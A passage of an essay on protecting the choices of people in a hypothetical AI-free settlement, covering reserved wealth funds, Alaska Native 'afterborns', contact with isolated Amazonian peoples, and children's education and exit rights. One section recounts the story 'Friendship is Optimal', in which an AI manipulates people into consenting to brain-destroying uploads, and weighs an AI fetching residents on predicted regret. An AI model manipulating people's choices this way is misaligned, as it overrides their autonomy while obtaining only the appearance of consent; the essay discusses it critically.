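The remedies that Trammell and Patel discuss would also apply to the fund. They favour progressive taxes on capital, especially on large inheritances, and consider requiring rich people to spend a minimum amount each year. Such rules target exactly this kind of fund, which pays out nothing for sixty years. The drafters would need an exemption, and the people inside could reasonably ask to limit it, for example to the settlers' original share of the economy.

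Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, thinks this picture depends on an extreme case in which labour's share of income falls to zero. That happens only if machines can replace people perfectly at every task, or if capital keeps accumulating forever because its return never drops below what investors require. Capital's share might instead rise to 60% or 70% and stop there. Fast progress also makes machines obsolete sooner, so they have to earn more to be worth buying.

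If Albrecht is right, the applicants will have some labour to sell, although skills learned in a place that has been without AI for sixty years may not earn them much. The point about obsolete machines is more useful to a drafter. Computers bought in year 0 would be scrap by year 60, so the fund has to own something that keeps renewing itself, such as shares in many companies.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the worry is overblown. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), he urges readers to stop dreaming of owning a bigger moon than everyone else and to do something kind that the future might remember. In *Open Thread 415*, he calculates that after hundredfold growth, redistributing 1% of wealth would keep people without savings well off, and that after millionfold growth, 0.0001% would be enough. In the United States, charity already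 redistributes about 2% of income, and government about 25%.

This is a good answer to the fear of poverty, and if it is right, looking after a thousand late joiners would cost almost nothing. But they would depend on other people's goodwill, and a new government could withdraw the support. A fund in their own names would at least give them property they could defend in court.

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) objects that the gap would affect lifespans as well as luxuries. In the far future, more resources would let a person live longer, so someone with a thousandth of another person's resources would die about a thousand times sooner. Even the owner of one galaxy would live an extremely long time, as the post concedes, so an eighty-year-old founder with a failing heart would probably accept that share.

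Everyone in this argument has so far assumed that property survives. Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that debates about the economics of AI often rest on unstated assumptions, and this looks like one. Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) attributes the idea of trading AI shares for galaxies to "a huge lack of imagination". Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that shares, property and guns will protect nobody, not even billionaires. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* replied that property might well survive if AI follows the specification its developer wrote, without trying to redistribute everything.

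If the pessimists are right, the settlers' fund is worthless, but so is everyone else's wealth, and the settlers have lost nothing by asking for it. The fund matters if something enforces claims. Enforcement is difficult in space because news of a theft in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive. Forethought proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" that stops colonists from seizing what belongs to others. Such a guard could protect a reserved galaxy for as long as its owners stayed away. It would also enforce any mistake in the original rules, so Forethought wants people to reflect carefully before making those rules permanent.

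### Dividing the pool again

The people inside could also keep some resources in common and periodically redivide them equally among everyone present. Late joiners would then not need a fund. Someone who arrived the day before a division would get the same share as someone whose family had been there since year 0, however fast the economy had grown.

The weakness of this rule is that shares depend on the head count. If *A* people live inside and *n* newcomers arrive, the newcomers together get *n*/(*A* + *n*) of the pool. If the AI order can copy people, and everyone inside makes *k* copies, the newcomers get *n*/((1 + *k*)*A* + *n*). With 99 copies each, a newcomer's share falls to about a hundredth of what it was. *Stratified Utopia* describes everyone having millions of copies in space, which would cut the share to less than a millionth. If each copy gets a full share, people have a strong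 reason to make copies just before the division, even if they mean no harm.

Births have the same effect more slowly. Trammell and Patel write that if governments managed to cap inequality, the future could belong to the people with the most children.

A milder version hands out resources in stages. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, the AI Futures Project has suggested distributing 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. Applicants in year 60 would have missed only the first round. The post itself proposes dividing everything within 1,000 light years now and leaving each further shell of 1,000 light years to a later competition or civic process. If stars were spread evenly, the first of these shells would hold seven times as much as the region inside it, so most of the wealth would still be open to latecomers. Stages also let people correct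 a bad rule before the next round.

A commenter on that post pointed out that people could break the scheme by cloning themselves. The author suggested treating all of a person's clones as one claimant. That protects newcomers, but it awkwardly requires two copies who have lived apart for sixty years to share one claim.

A better rule would take each copy's share out of the original's. People could then make as many copies as they liked without reducing the share of a stranger from the settlement. Treating children the same way would be too harsh, since most of the thousand applicants would end up with a fraction of a grandparent's share. Children could get full shares, because people can't have children nearly as fast as they could make copies.

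A fund can lose value through poor investment returns, while a newcomer's equal share of a common pool can shrink if copying increases the number of people living inside. Each arrangement avoids the other's risk, so a cautious drafter might ask for some of each.

### The Alaska Natives born too late

Alaska offers a real example of what happens to people who miss a division of resources. In December 1971, the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act ended Indigenous land claims across the state. *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations* explains that, in return, new for-profit corporations received $962.5 million and 44 million acres of traditional land, which they manage for their Native shareholders. The act led to thirteen regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations.

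The reporter Meghan Sullivan writes that to qualify, a person had to be at least one quarter Alaska Native and born by December 18, 1971. Each person who qualified got 100 shares in a corporation. A child born the following week got nothing, and Alaskans came to call people born after the cutoff "afterborns".

Afterborns could still inherit shares, which *P.L. 92–203* (U.S. Congress, 1971) allows to pass by will or to the legal heirs. But four children who split a parent's 100 shares get only 25 each, and until the parent dies they have no shares and no vote on what happens to the land.

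Congress revisited the question in *Public Law 100-241* (1988), which let the shareholders of each corporation decide whether to admit people born after the cutoff. Under *Sec. 1606* of the U.S. Code, a regional corporation may also issue new shares, free or for a price, to Natives who have reached 65 and to people who were eligible in 1971 but never enrolled. The regional corporation Chugach calls this second group "Leftouts". They are the closest match to a founder who opted out, since they could have had a share in year 0 but for whatever reason didn't get one.

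By about 2001, only three of the thirteen regional corporations had used this permission to admit afterborns. Arctic Slope and NANA enrolled shareholders' children automatically at birth, though NANA required them to be at least a quarter Native. Doyon admitted people born through 1992, which brought in twenty years' worth of afterborns but left out everyone born later. More corporations have admitted afterborns since then.

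Much of the delay came from the money existing shareholders would lose. If a corporation pays $1 million in dividends to 8,000 shareholders, each gets $125. If it admits 4,000 afterborns on equal terms, each gets about $83, so the existing shareholders had to vote to give up a third of their dividend. Some had fought for the act for the sake of future generations and hated to leave the young out, but others depended on the money.

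Younger people can still have less say. In Utqiaġvik, on the Arctic coast, the village corporation owns 340 square miles of mostly empty land, and several generations often crowd into one house. Many younger residents would like to use the land for housing, but Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) found that owners born before the cutoff had the most influence.

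The Alaska case also bears on whether people should be able to sell their shares. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* recommends a ban on selling, and points to Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people sold their vouchers for state companies cheaply and a few buyers gained control. Congress originally meant to let Alaska Natives sell their shares after twenty years, but later barred sales unless the corporation chooses to allow them (*ANCSA at 35*, 2007). A White House paper in the Reagan Library objected to "paternalistic" provisions in the amendment bill. The complaint has some force, since a ban also stops people who badly need the cash from selling. But if shareholders had sold out in the 1990s, there might have been little left for the afterborns to join. The founders' grandchildren would face the same danger if a founder could sell the family's reserved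 share in year 1.

Late joiners from the settlement would probably find it harder than the afterborns to win such a vote. The afterborns were the shareholders' own children, nieces and neighbours, yet most corporations took decades to admit them or didn't admit them at all, and the settlers would be strangers. However, a thousand settlers would take almost nothing from a population of billions, whereas 4,000 newcomers are a serious expense for a corporation with 8,000 shareholders. Even so, the drafters shouldn't leave the matter to a vote in year 60. Arctic Slope's rule, which enrolls children at birth, is a better model because enrollment doesn't depend on a vote by the people who would lose by it.

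## Staying in contact and receiving a request to return

By year 60, most people in the settlement know the outside world only from older people's stories. They can't claim a reserved share or ask to join that world if they don't know that the share exists or that the world would accept them. But telling them about the cures available there changes the life the founders chose.

Governments in the Amazon have faced a version of this dilemma for decades with isolated Indigenous peoples. The governments' experience is the best available evidence of what happens when such a group approaches outsiders, and of how easily outsiders can misread the approach.

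### How residents could learn of the offer

The people outside could wait for a request to return without contacting the community. This works well enough for the founders, who remember the world they left and can ask in year 2 to go back. Their grandchildren know that world only from hearsay, which may be sixty years out of date.

A standing notice is a fixed text in a place that everyone knows, such as a border post or a library. It could state that the outside world still exists, that residents can return to it and that most illnesses can be treated there, and explain where to go. Residents who would rather not know can stay away. But whoever looks after the place may badly want their neighbours to stay, and could remove the notice or discourage people from reading it.

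Periodic offers reach people who would not otherwise hear that they can return, but also people who moved to the settlement to get away from such letters. If offers come every ten years and residents can accept only in the year one comes, someone who changes her mind in year 11 has to wait nine years. An offer should therefore be only a reminder of a right that residents can use on any day.

The outside world could also appoint a go-between who answers residents' questions but volunteers nothing. A woman who finds a lump in her breast could ask whether doctors outside can cure it, without hearing about anything else. In a small place, though, everyone will see her visit the go-between, so he should also have an ordinary job, perhaps running the shop, that gives people other reasons to come.

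A drafter could combine the notice with a go-between and add a short reminder about every ten years. Founders can fairly ask for less than that for themselves, but their request doesn't settle what their children may know.

### Leaving isolated peoples alone

Officials who keep their distance from isolated peoples can't be sure how many people they are protecting. Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples' rights, counts 196 isolated groups in ten countries, according to the Brazilian organization CTI (2025). Brazil and Peru have 90% of the confirmed groups in the Amazon. Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, Funai, recognizes 114 groups but has confirmed only 28 (Agência Brasil, 2025), while the Catholic missionary council Cimi counts 119.

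For much of the twentieth century, Brazilian government expeditions left machetes and pots in the forest to draw isolated groups out, and infections then killed many of those who came. The Panará numbered several hundred when an expedition reached them in 1973, and two years later only 79 were left. In Peru, loggers made contact with the Nahua in 1984, and about half of them died within a few years. Brazil made non-contact its general rule in 1987. Funai, its Indigenous affairs agency, now guards these groups' territory, watches from a distance and leaves any approach to the group itself. Peru adopted a similar principle in a 2006 law.

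The UN human rights office published guidelines in 2012 for isolated peoples in the Amazon and the Gran Chaco, a dry lowland farther south. The guidelines base non-contact on self-determination, so governments should respect a people's avoidance of outsiders as its own decision, which only that people may reverse. UN experts spent ten days in Brazil in June 2026 and promised further recommendations, which CTI (2026) expected to cover land rights and cross-border cooperation.

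Non-contact takes a lot of preparation. Funai hired and trained local Indigenous staff near an isolated group in the state of Acre who knew the area and the group's way of life. When the group appeared, the staff talked with the nearest village while Funai met with health officials to follow events (A Gazeta do Acre, 2024). The settlement would need similar arrangements. A doctor, an interpreter and a place to stay should be ready before anyone asks to return, even if nobody uses them for decades.

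The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill criticized the policy in *Science* in 2015. They argued that small isolated groups are unlikely to survive in the long run, and that many would choose contact if they knew it need not lead to massacre or slavery. They wanted governments to initiate careful, well-planned contact.

They are right that people may refuse contact without knowing what it could offer. Survival International defines uncontacted peoples as those who avoid outsiders while knowing that they exist, according to Reuters' *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026), and Agência Brasil notes that they usually keep away because outsiders have been violent to them. If someone has met only armed loggers, nobody can tell from her refusal of them what she would think of a clinic. But a team sent to tell her about the clinic might infect her with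 influenza, and she would have had no say in that risk.

India has made the same judgment about North Sentinel Island. Government expeditions brought gifts to the islanders from the 1960s, and in 1991 some islanders took coconuts from the visitors' hands. Officials later ended the visits, partly for fear of disease. People who cite the island as a model for an AI-run world tend to leave out the fear of disease. Some participants in the forum debates about a right to normalcy think the best outcome would be an informed choice for each islander. Nobody can offer that today without disrupting the islanders' lives and probably making them worse. If a superintelligence could make the offer safely, much of the case for never contacting them would disappear.

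### What three groups asked for

In June 2014, seven people crossed from Peru into Brazil and approached Simpatia, an Ashaninka village on the Envira River. They carried bows and arrows and seemed anxious, and none of the onlookers understood their language, according to Rutgers University's *Livia Souza leads efforts to document the language of an Amazonian tribe*. CTI recounts that the villagers notified Funai, which arrived with a doctor, health officials and interpreters from another Indigenous people, the Jaminawa.

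The visitors caught flu anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Brazil makes contact with members of isolated tribe in Amazon* (2014) reported that Funai treated them at a remote outpost before they went home. Through the interpreters, they described attacks by non-Indigenous people in Peru. Milanez and Shepard (2014) wrote that survivors gave detailed accounts of these crimes, and that Funai began planning medical help for related settlements still in isolation. According to IHU Unisinos (2014), the visitors also told officials about other isolated groups, some allies and some enemies, that Funai had not known existed. The visitors had come looking for a safer place to live. Brazil now classes these people, who call themselves the Tsapanawa, as recently contacted.

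The system worked fairly well, since the neighbours passed on the news and a doctor came. But visitors who go home after catching flu can infect relatives who have never met an outsider. So a plan to receive people safely must also cover sending them home.

On November 16, 2026, about 20 isolated Awá approached a Funai post and the Guajajara village of Tawari, in the state of Maranhão. According to ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026), they apparently asked a government team for yams, which they took back into the forest. *Quem são os awá, grupo indígena isolado* (Oropeza, 2026) reports instead that the villagers offered the yams. The government set up a coordination room to manage any further contact (Ferreira, 2026, *Indígenas isolados se aproximam de aldeia e governo fica em alerta*). Funai activated a contingency plan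 to limit the risk of infection and told Reuters that it was still not seeking contact.

Brazil's Ministry of Indigenous Peoples cautioned that a brief encounter doesn't mean a group has chosen permanent contact. A promise to the settlers should include the same caution. If officials treat every visit to the border as a decision to rejoin, people who want only a little help, such as antibiotics, will stop coming. Officials should also record who spoke first, because two accounts of an encounter involving a few yams already disagree about this.

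Oropeza also describes an earlier case in which settled Awá met two isolated sisters, Amakaria and Jakarewyj, and Jakarewyj's son Irahoa. Loggers had surrounded the three, who had flu and tuberculosis and had grown too weak to hunt. The villagers warned them that the loggers would kill them if they didn't come along, and they came. Their decision was sincere and probably saved their lives, but nobody can tell from it whether they would have left the forest if there had been no loggers.

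### Persuasion by an AI

Pressure from a very persuasive AI would be much harder to notice than a nearby chainsaw. In *Import AI 422*, Clark (2025) summarizes an experiment with about 9,000 participants in which more capable models tended to be more persuasive. Those models were far from superintelligent.

Kaarel's *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* proposes a rule against manipulating people's decision to move into the AI-free galaxy, and the rule requires that earlier manipulation be undone. A resident's request to leave needs the same protection, but undoing manipulation is an awkward remedy. To undo a persuasive message, an AI would have to argue with the resident again or alter her memory, and either would give it more influence over her. Limiting what the AI may tell her in the first place is safer.

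A rule that only requires consent would not be enough. In *Friendship is Optimal*, a 2012 story by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, an AI runs an online game based on *My Little Pony* and aims to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It decides the best way to do this is to upload them, which means moving their minds into its world and destroying their brains. It isn't allowed to upload anyone without their consent. But as the fan encyclopedia TV Tropes notes, it has complete knowledge of people's minds, so it can find out what would make each of them agree. It makes many people's lives outside the game worse until the game looks better, and eventually almost everyone on Earth consents.

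People in the story are happy after uploading, but the AI could have correctly predicted this, so their happiness is not evidence that they chose freely. The AI also never offers a less drastic compromise, such as a fully convincing virtual world they could visit while keeping their bodies, presumably because that would satisfy its own goal less efficiently. An AI order might similarly offer the settlers a hospital on its side of the border and never mention that a doctor could come to them.

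### Checking that a request is a person's own

Officials could begin by meeting the need where the person lives. If a woman asks to leave because her son is ill, a doctor should visit him, with no conditions, and someone should ask her again when he is well. She may no longer want to leave, because what she wanted was his treatment. If she still does, she probably has another reason. The same test would have suited the three Awá if someone had been able to remove the loggers first.

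The AI order should also keep a public record of every message it sends into the settlement, and use fixed texts that people wrote and approved, not conversations tailored to each resident. Independent researchers could then test whether the wording steers people. Suppose they randomly assign 500 residents to receive one version of a notice and another 500 to receive a second version with the same facts. If 100 people in the first group ask to leave and only 20 in the second, about 80 of the first group's requests are due to the wording. The test can't identify those 80 people or detect a bias that both versions share. It also can't show which version is fairer, since the second might be so dull that people missed the point.

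Founders can help by leaving instructions in year 0. One might write that she would want to leave for medical treatment or to be near her sister, but that if she asks to be uploaded, others should suspect manipulation. This comes close to Kaarel's ideal of asking the person as she was before AGI. People born in the settlement have no such earlier self, so an interviewer has to rely on what they can explain now. The interviewer should be a human who gains nothing from the answer, ideally someone who once left the settlement and remembers what it was like.

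These checks could easily become a way of keeping people out, because all wishes have causes and an official who looks hard enough will find an outside influence behind any of them. Nobody makes a woman who moves from a village to Paris prove that no film gave her the idea. The amount of checking should depend on what the person returning could later undo. A month's visit needs almost none, and emergency treatment should never have to wait for an interview. It is reasonable to ask someone twice, some months apart, before permanently changing their brain.

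### Acting on predicted regret

A superintelligence might predict that a resident will regret staying long before she feels any regret. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 founders will come to regret it, and that an AI correctly identifies 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It flags 475 people who will regret staying and 475 who won't. If it fetched everyone it flagged, half of them would have been content to stay.

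Greater accuracy would shrink the second group. If the AI were right about 99.9% of people in each group, it would wrongly flag only nine or ten. So the case against fetching people can't depend on mistakes alone. A stronger objection is that people can regret either choice. A woman might miss her sister if she stayed and her daughter if she left. The AI would have to compare her two possible lives. It could also make its forecast come true by fetching her and giving her a very pleasant life, much as the AI in *Friendship is Optimal* does.

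Idealized values also leave the question open, because someone has to choose the age at which to calculate them. One participant in the debate over North Sentinel guessed that a newborn's idealized values would almost always favor enhancement, while an adult's rarely would. An AI that used only the newborns' values could justify taking every child from the island, which the adults' idealized values would surely forbid.

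The AI could still use its forecasts to prepare. If it expects forty people to ask to return within five years, the outside world can have forty beds ready. It shouldn't use the forecasts to choose when to approach someone, since a woman might be easiest to persuade the week after her husband's funeral. The forecasts also require information about the residents' lives, so the founders should decide in year 0 how much monitoring they will accept.

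A founder could give the AI permission in advance to ask her again. Someone who moves at twenty might write, "If you think I'll regret this, ask me again at forty." The AI would then be following her instruction. It should still only ask, and accept a second refusal.

### What better medicine wouldn't solve

Contact would be easier with the settlers than with isolated Amazonian peoples. The founders would have lived in the outside world, would share at least one language with it, and could state in writing how they want outsiders to approach them. Funai has to infer a group's wishes from footprints and a few encounters. The AI order could also keep intruders away from the border, so fewer settlers would seek contact because they were in danger.

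A superintelligence could probably prevent the infections too. People born in the settlement might have no immunity to germs that had evolved outside for sixty years, but the superintelligence could develop vaccines, test visitors, and treat anyone who fell ill before the disease spread. The strongest practical reason for avoiding contact with isolated peoples in the Amazon would then no longer apply.

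Cultural shock may be harder to prevent than disease. Someone who has spent a week outside can't forget how long people live there, and will probably tell her family. A midwife who has delivered every child in the village for thirty years may find that nobody wants her help after a visiting doctor shows what outside medicine can do. An AI could introduce such knowledge slowly and kindly, but it couldn't make the village forget it without tampering with people's memories, the kind of interference the founders moved away to avoid.

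### Signs that the channel has failed

If nobody ever asks to leave, the outside world should be suspicious. Suppose the settlement keeps a population of 10,000 and each resident independently has a chance *p* of asking in a given year. Over 60 years, or 600,000 person-years, the probability of no requests at all is (1 − *p*)^600,000. Even if *p* is only one in 100,000, that probability is about 0.25%. Either these people are more contented than almost any known population, or some of them want to leave and can't tell anyone outside. An outsider could check by asking a few residents what they would do if they wanted to leave, and whether anyone would try to stop them.

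A rise in requests can also be a sign of trouble in the settlement. The Pulitzer Center reported that Funai made contact with five isolated groups between 1987 and 2013, and that three groups then initiated contact within 18 months. The rate rose from about one contact every five years to two a year. *Some Isolated Tribes in the Amazon Are Initiating Contact* (Wallace, 2015) described officials in Brazil and Peru reconsidering non-contact as the forest shrank. In Acre, the isolated Mashco were appearing more often on the Brazilian side, possibly because of extreme weather and pressure on their land in Peru (A Gazeta do Acre, 2024). If requests from the settlement suddenly rise, someone should find out whether the harvest has failed before concluding that the outside world has become more attractive.

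A rush of requests just after an offer is the hardest to interpret. If the thousand applicants in year 60 write within a month of receiving a new notice, the notice may have manipulated them, or they may have wanted to leave for years and only just learned that they could. Old diaries and conversations with friends might show which is true. Officials could also send a plainer notice a year later. A long-standing backlog should mostly have cleared by then, so if another thousand people apply, the notices are probably changing people's minds, and someone independent should examine their content.

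## Protecting the choice of people born in the separate community

By year 60, hardly anyone in the settlement will have chosen to live there. Suppose the population stays at 10,000, everyone dies at exactly 80, and there are equal numbers of people at every age. Only the 250 residents aged 78 or older were adults in year 0. Another 2,250 came as children, and the remaining 7,500 were born there. Read strictly, a promise that "people who opted out may return" covers only those 250 and will cover nobody by year 62.

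The drafters can fix the wording by giving descendants the same right. Making that right usable is harder, because the people who chose the settlement also choose what its children read, whom they meet and what they believe about the outside world.

### When isolation becomes cheap

Parents have always tried to pass on their beliefs, with only partial success. Keeping a child away from the wider culture takes constant work, and the substitutes for that culture are often worse. Children raised this way may later struggle to earn a living. Most eventually leave home and outlive the elders who made the rules.

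Some people who work on AI safety fear that AI will remove all these limits. They imagine a future that has otherwise gone well, in which AI stays under human control, no single person seizes power, everyone has an income, and governments neither require nor forbid people to shield their children. In that world, an AI could write ten thousand novels that fit a church's values and are as gripping as any bestseller. It could teach excellent calculus without mentioning evolution, and it could read every message a child receives. Nobody would need a job, so lacking ordinary qualifications would cost a child little money.

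Parents would also have better reasons to isolate their children. AI could make entertainment much more addictive, and it would become worthwhile to study ordinary people for months to manipulate them, as fraudsters now do only with the very rich. A mother who isolated her daughter to protect her from these things would be right about the danger, even if she also kept her from learning sciences such as geology.

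Longer lives make the problem worse. If the founders accept medicine that stops ageing, the number of surviving adults rises from 250 to several thousand, and they may still run the council in year 1000. Their great-grandchildren would then never take over the community, so they could not change its rules.

Optimists reply that few people would want this if they thought carefully, since most would rather believe what is true. That may be less true of most people than of the people optimists know. Someone who learns that further reflection would end her faith can stop reflecting, and if one AI tells her that her faith is unfounded, she can switch to another that doesn't.

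Another reply is that nobody would sell an AI that stopped people from ever talking to an honest one. Most people would eventually talk to one, out of curiosity or by accident, and an honest AI that cared about them could keep talking until they had worked things through. But parents can't easily tell an honest stranger from a manipulative one, so they might reasonably have a trusted AI screen all strangers, which would block the honest ones too. To avoid this, a drafter can exempt one channel that both sides have inspected in advance and let parents filter everything else.

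### What AI companies' rules allow

Some participants in this debate said that a community's leaders could instruct a model not to be objective, and they are mostly right about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They were answering others who thought that AI companies' published rules already prevent the scenario because they require models to be objective.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives fixed "root" rules the most authority, followed by instructions from OpenAI, then the developer who builds an app on the model, then the user. The rules on objectivity and not lying are only defaults, which a developer can override. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model should comply even though the user may not know about the instruction. In another, a bot correctly follows an instruction to be vague about which model it runs on.

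Under these terms, a church could probably build a tutor that taught children the Earth is 6,000 years old. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some intentional deception, and the company promises not to let its models be used for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". It is unclear whether either rule would cover parents who sincerely believe what the tutor teaches.

Later documents leave this mostly unchanged. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) keeps truthfulness and objectivity as defaults, though only an explicit instruction can override them. The company also promises never to use its own system messages to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false premises, but they list no change to who may override the defaults. A root rule from October 2025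 discourages language that could isolate people. But the rule concerns users who depend on a chatbot, and a girl with forty cousins and no contact with anyone else has plenty of ties to real people.

Parents have less power over ChatGPT itself. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes controls that let parents with linked accounts set quiet hours and study hours, manage selected settings, and receive alerts in a few high-risk situations. None of these controls would remove evolution from ChatGPT's answers. But a father who dislikes those answers can keep ChatGPT out of the house and give his children the church's tutor.

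OpenAI gives developers this latitude partly because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". This is reasonable for an adult who can try another app, but it doesn't protect a ten-year-old who has never seen another one and whose father chooses the software.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets stricter limits for Claude, Anthropic's model. A business or church that builds on Claude may restrict the topics Claude discusses, but may not use it to give users false information that could deceive them, or to withhold information in ways that damage their interests. Claude may answer within a framework that is clear from context, for example by explaining what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot. It could therefore tell a pupil what her church teaches about the age of the Earth. If she sincerely asked how old the Earth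 is, Claude could decline to answer, but it couldn't present 6,000 years as the truth.

By default, Claude would also tell her that it couldn't help with this, so that she could ask elsewhere. That protects her because she learns that there is an answer someone doesn't want her to have, but she still needs somewhere else to ask.

A drafter shouldn't rely on either company, because the promise to the settlement has to last sixty years and OpenAI updated its rules four times between September 2025 and August 2026. A community with enough money could also train its own model. The rule that children must have one honest source of information therefore belongs in the settlement's founding agreement, where both the residents and the outside world can enforce it.

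### Is freedom to leave enough?

Political philosophers have long argued about how far a liberal state may interfere with illiberal communities. Chandran Kukathas took the most hands-off position, in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and later in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He argued that people may associate with whomever they like and live by whatever rules they accept. A community's authority rests on its members' willingness to stay, so outsiders should leave it alone as long as members are free to go and a wider society will take them in. Kukathas did not think the community had to make leaving easy. In his view, members who would lose a great deal by leaving are still free to leave, just as a surgeon with an enormous salary is free to resign.

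Susan Moller Okin objected in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002) that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry younger, and learn from early childhood that obedience is their duty. A girl may have the same formal right to leave as her brother but be far less able to use it. Okin added that leaving is a poor remedy even for women who could manage it, because they must give up their family and everything familiar to be treated fairly.

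In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry distinguished the losses that people may fairly face for leaving a community from those they may not. Some losses are part of leaving itself, as when a Catholic who leaves the Church loses its sacraments. Others follow from people's freedom to choose their company, so the state can't make old friends keep inviting a leaver to dinner. But a community has no right to take a leaver's house or get her fired, and the state should prevent that or compensate her. Barry also thought the state should make sure every child gets an education good enough for life outside the community.

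The best argument for Kukathas's view is that a government with the power to inspect every school, to check that children could leave the community, could also decide what they learn. Canada, the United States and Australia removed Indigenous children from their families for generations, and officials often claimed to be preparing them for a better life in the wider society. An AI order would be far more powerful than any of those governments.

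Kukathas's critics have a good answer about children. The freedom to leave is supposed to justify not interfering with the community, because people who stay when they could leave have in some sense agreed to live there. But a young woman's staying shows nothing about what she wants if she has never heard that she may leave, can't read the language spoken outside, and has no money for the journey. She first needs schooling and the means to leave. Kukathas's worry is still a reason to keep the required schooling short, publish the curriculum in full, and let residents teach most of it.

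A right to leave also does little for a daughter who loves the settlement but wants to study medicine outside it and come home to practise. The agreement should allow this, so that she doesn't have to choose between obeying the community completely and leaving it for good.

### Wisconsin v. Yoder

The United States Supreme Court faced a small version of this conflict in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until age sixteen. Three fathers, two Old Order Amish and one from a related Mennonite church, took their children out after eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen. A court fined each father five dollars. The men argued that high school would teach worldly values at the age when Amish children learn to farm, keep house and belong to their church. The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers.

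Wisconsin had argued that children who later left the Amish would be badly prepared for life outside. Chief Justice Warren Burger replied that the state had produced no specific evidence that many left, or that those who did became a burden on society. He thought their practical training and habits of hard work would serve them well.

This reply is based on the burden leavers place on other people and mostly leaves out what they lose themselves. In a society made rich by AI, that would leave children with almost no protection. Supporting a thousand newcomers who can't read would cost almost nothing, so no one could call them a burden, however much they regretted never learning to read.

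Justice William Douglas dissented in part. He pointed out that the case concerned the children's futures as well as their fathers' religion, and that a child might want to become a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer. One of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she objected to high school on religious grounds, so Douglas agreed with the ruling in her father's case. Nobody had asked the other two, and he would have sent their cases back so a court could hear from them.

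Asking Frieda Yoder for her view was clearly better than not asking, but she answered in open court, at a trial in which her father was a defendant, and few fifteen-year-olds would contradict their father there. A promise that relies on children's own views should require someone outside the family to ask them in private, more than once.

The settlement might not win such a case. Burger relied heavily on the Amish record of nearly three centuries as a self-sufficient religious community, and wrote that a merely philosophical rejection of modern life, like Thoreau's at Walden Pond, would not qualify. Founders who simply dislike AI would resemble Thoreau. The Amish case also concerned only one or two years of school, since the Amish accepted that their children needed reading, writing and arithmetic. The settlement's children might miss everything the outside world had learned since year 0.

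Opinions differ on what those two years are worth. In The Technium's *Why Technology Can't Fulfill*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes asking an Amish visitor, whom he calls Leon, whether Amish life could survive if children attended school up to tenth grade. Leon replied that teenagers of that age ache to be useful and learn more by doing real things. Kelly sympathized, but recalled that the books he read in high school had shown him possibilities he had never imagined. Leon never went to high school, yet was attending college in his thirties and hoped to become a doctor. His case shows that an able and determined person can start late, but not how many of his classmates could have done the same.

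### People who leave ultra-Orthodox communities in Israel

Israel has a much larger group of people who left a separate community with little secular schooling. Many ultra-Orthodox boys study religious texts almost full-time from about the age of thirteen, with little or no mathematics, English or science. A 2008 law lets their secondary schools receive partial state funding without teaching the core curriculum. Girls usually study more secular subjects, because many will later support husbands who continue religious study. Schooling is therefore a bigger obstacle for men who leave than for women who leave, the reverse of the pattern Okin described. Women may still find leaving harder for other reasons, such as early marriage and the risk of losing their children.

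Estimates of how many people leave ultra-Orthodox communities depend on how leaving is defined. Some researchers count adults who grew up ultra-Orthodox and no longer describe themselves that way, while others track pupils who change school systems. Estimates of around one in ten are common, but they may include people who became slightly less strict as well as people who abandoned religion altogether.

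Men who leave are more likely to have a job than men who stay, because many of those who stay study religion full time. But those who leave tend to earn less than other Jewish men their age. A man who wants a degree may first need a year or more of preparatory courses while paying rent, possibly without help from family. Missing school probably explains much of the difference in earnings, but it may not explain all of it, because people who leave are not a random sample of the community and many are also coping with a break from everyone they know.

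In the mid-2010s, about fifty former members sued the state for compensation. They argued that it had failed in its duty to educate them and left them unable to study or earn as other Israelis could. The state replied that their parents and schools had chosen the curriculum, and the court dismissed the claim.

That result should worry anyone drafting a promise for the settlement, because the people who missed out had nobody to hold responsible. The parents had acted within the law, the schools had taught what they said they would, and the state had allowed it. The founding agreement can avoid this by naming who owes each child an education and who pays if she doesn't get one. If the outside world has approved the settlement's schools, it is fair for the outside world to pay.

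Charities do much of the practical work. Hillel, founded by volunteers in 1991, offers leavers counselling, emergency housing and help with their studies. Out for Change, a newer organization run by leavers, also lobbies for their rights. Footsteps does similar work in New York. These charities exist because a leaver usually first needs a bed and someone who understands the community she left, and government offices are not good at providing that understanding. The settlement's earliest leavers could run a similar service for later ones if someone outside the settlement paid them.

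A superintelligent tutor might make the schooling problem much smaller. If it could teach a twenty-year-old ten years of mathematics in six months, her parents' choice of school would disadvantage her far less. But she would still have to know that the tutor existed and believe that she was capable of learning. Some abilities may also be learnable only before a certain age, even with such a tutor.

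### Rumspringa

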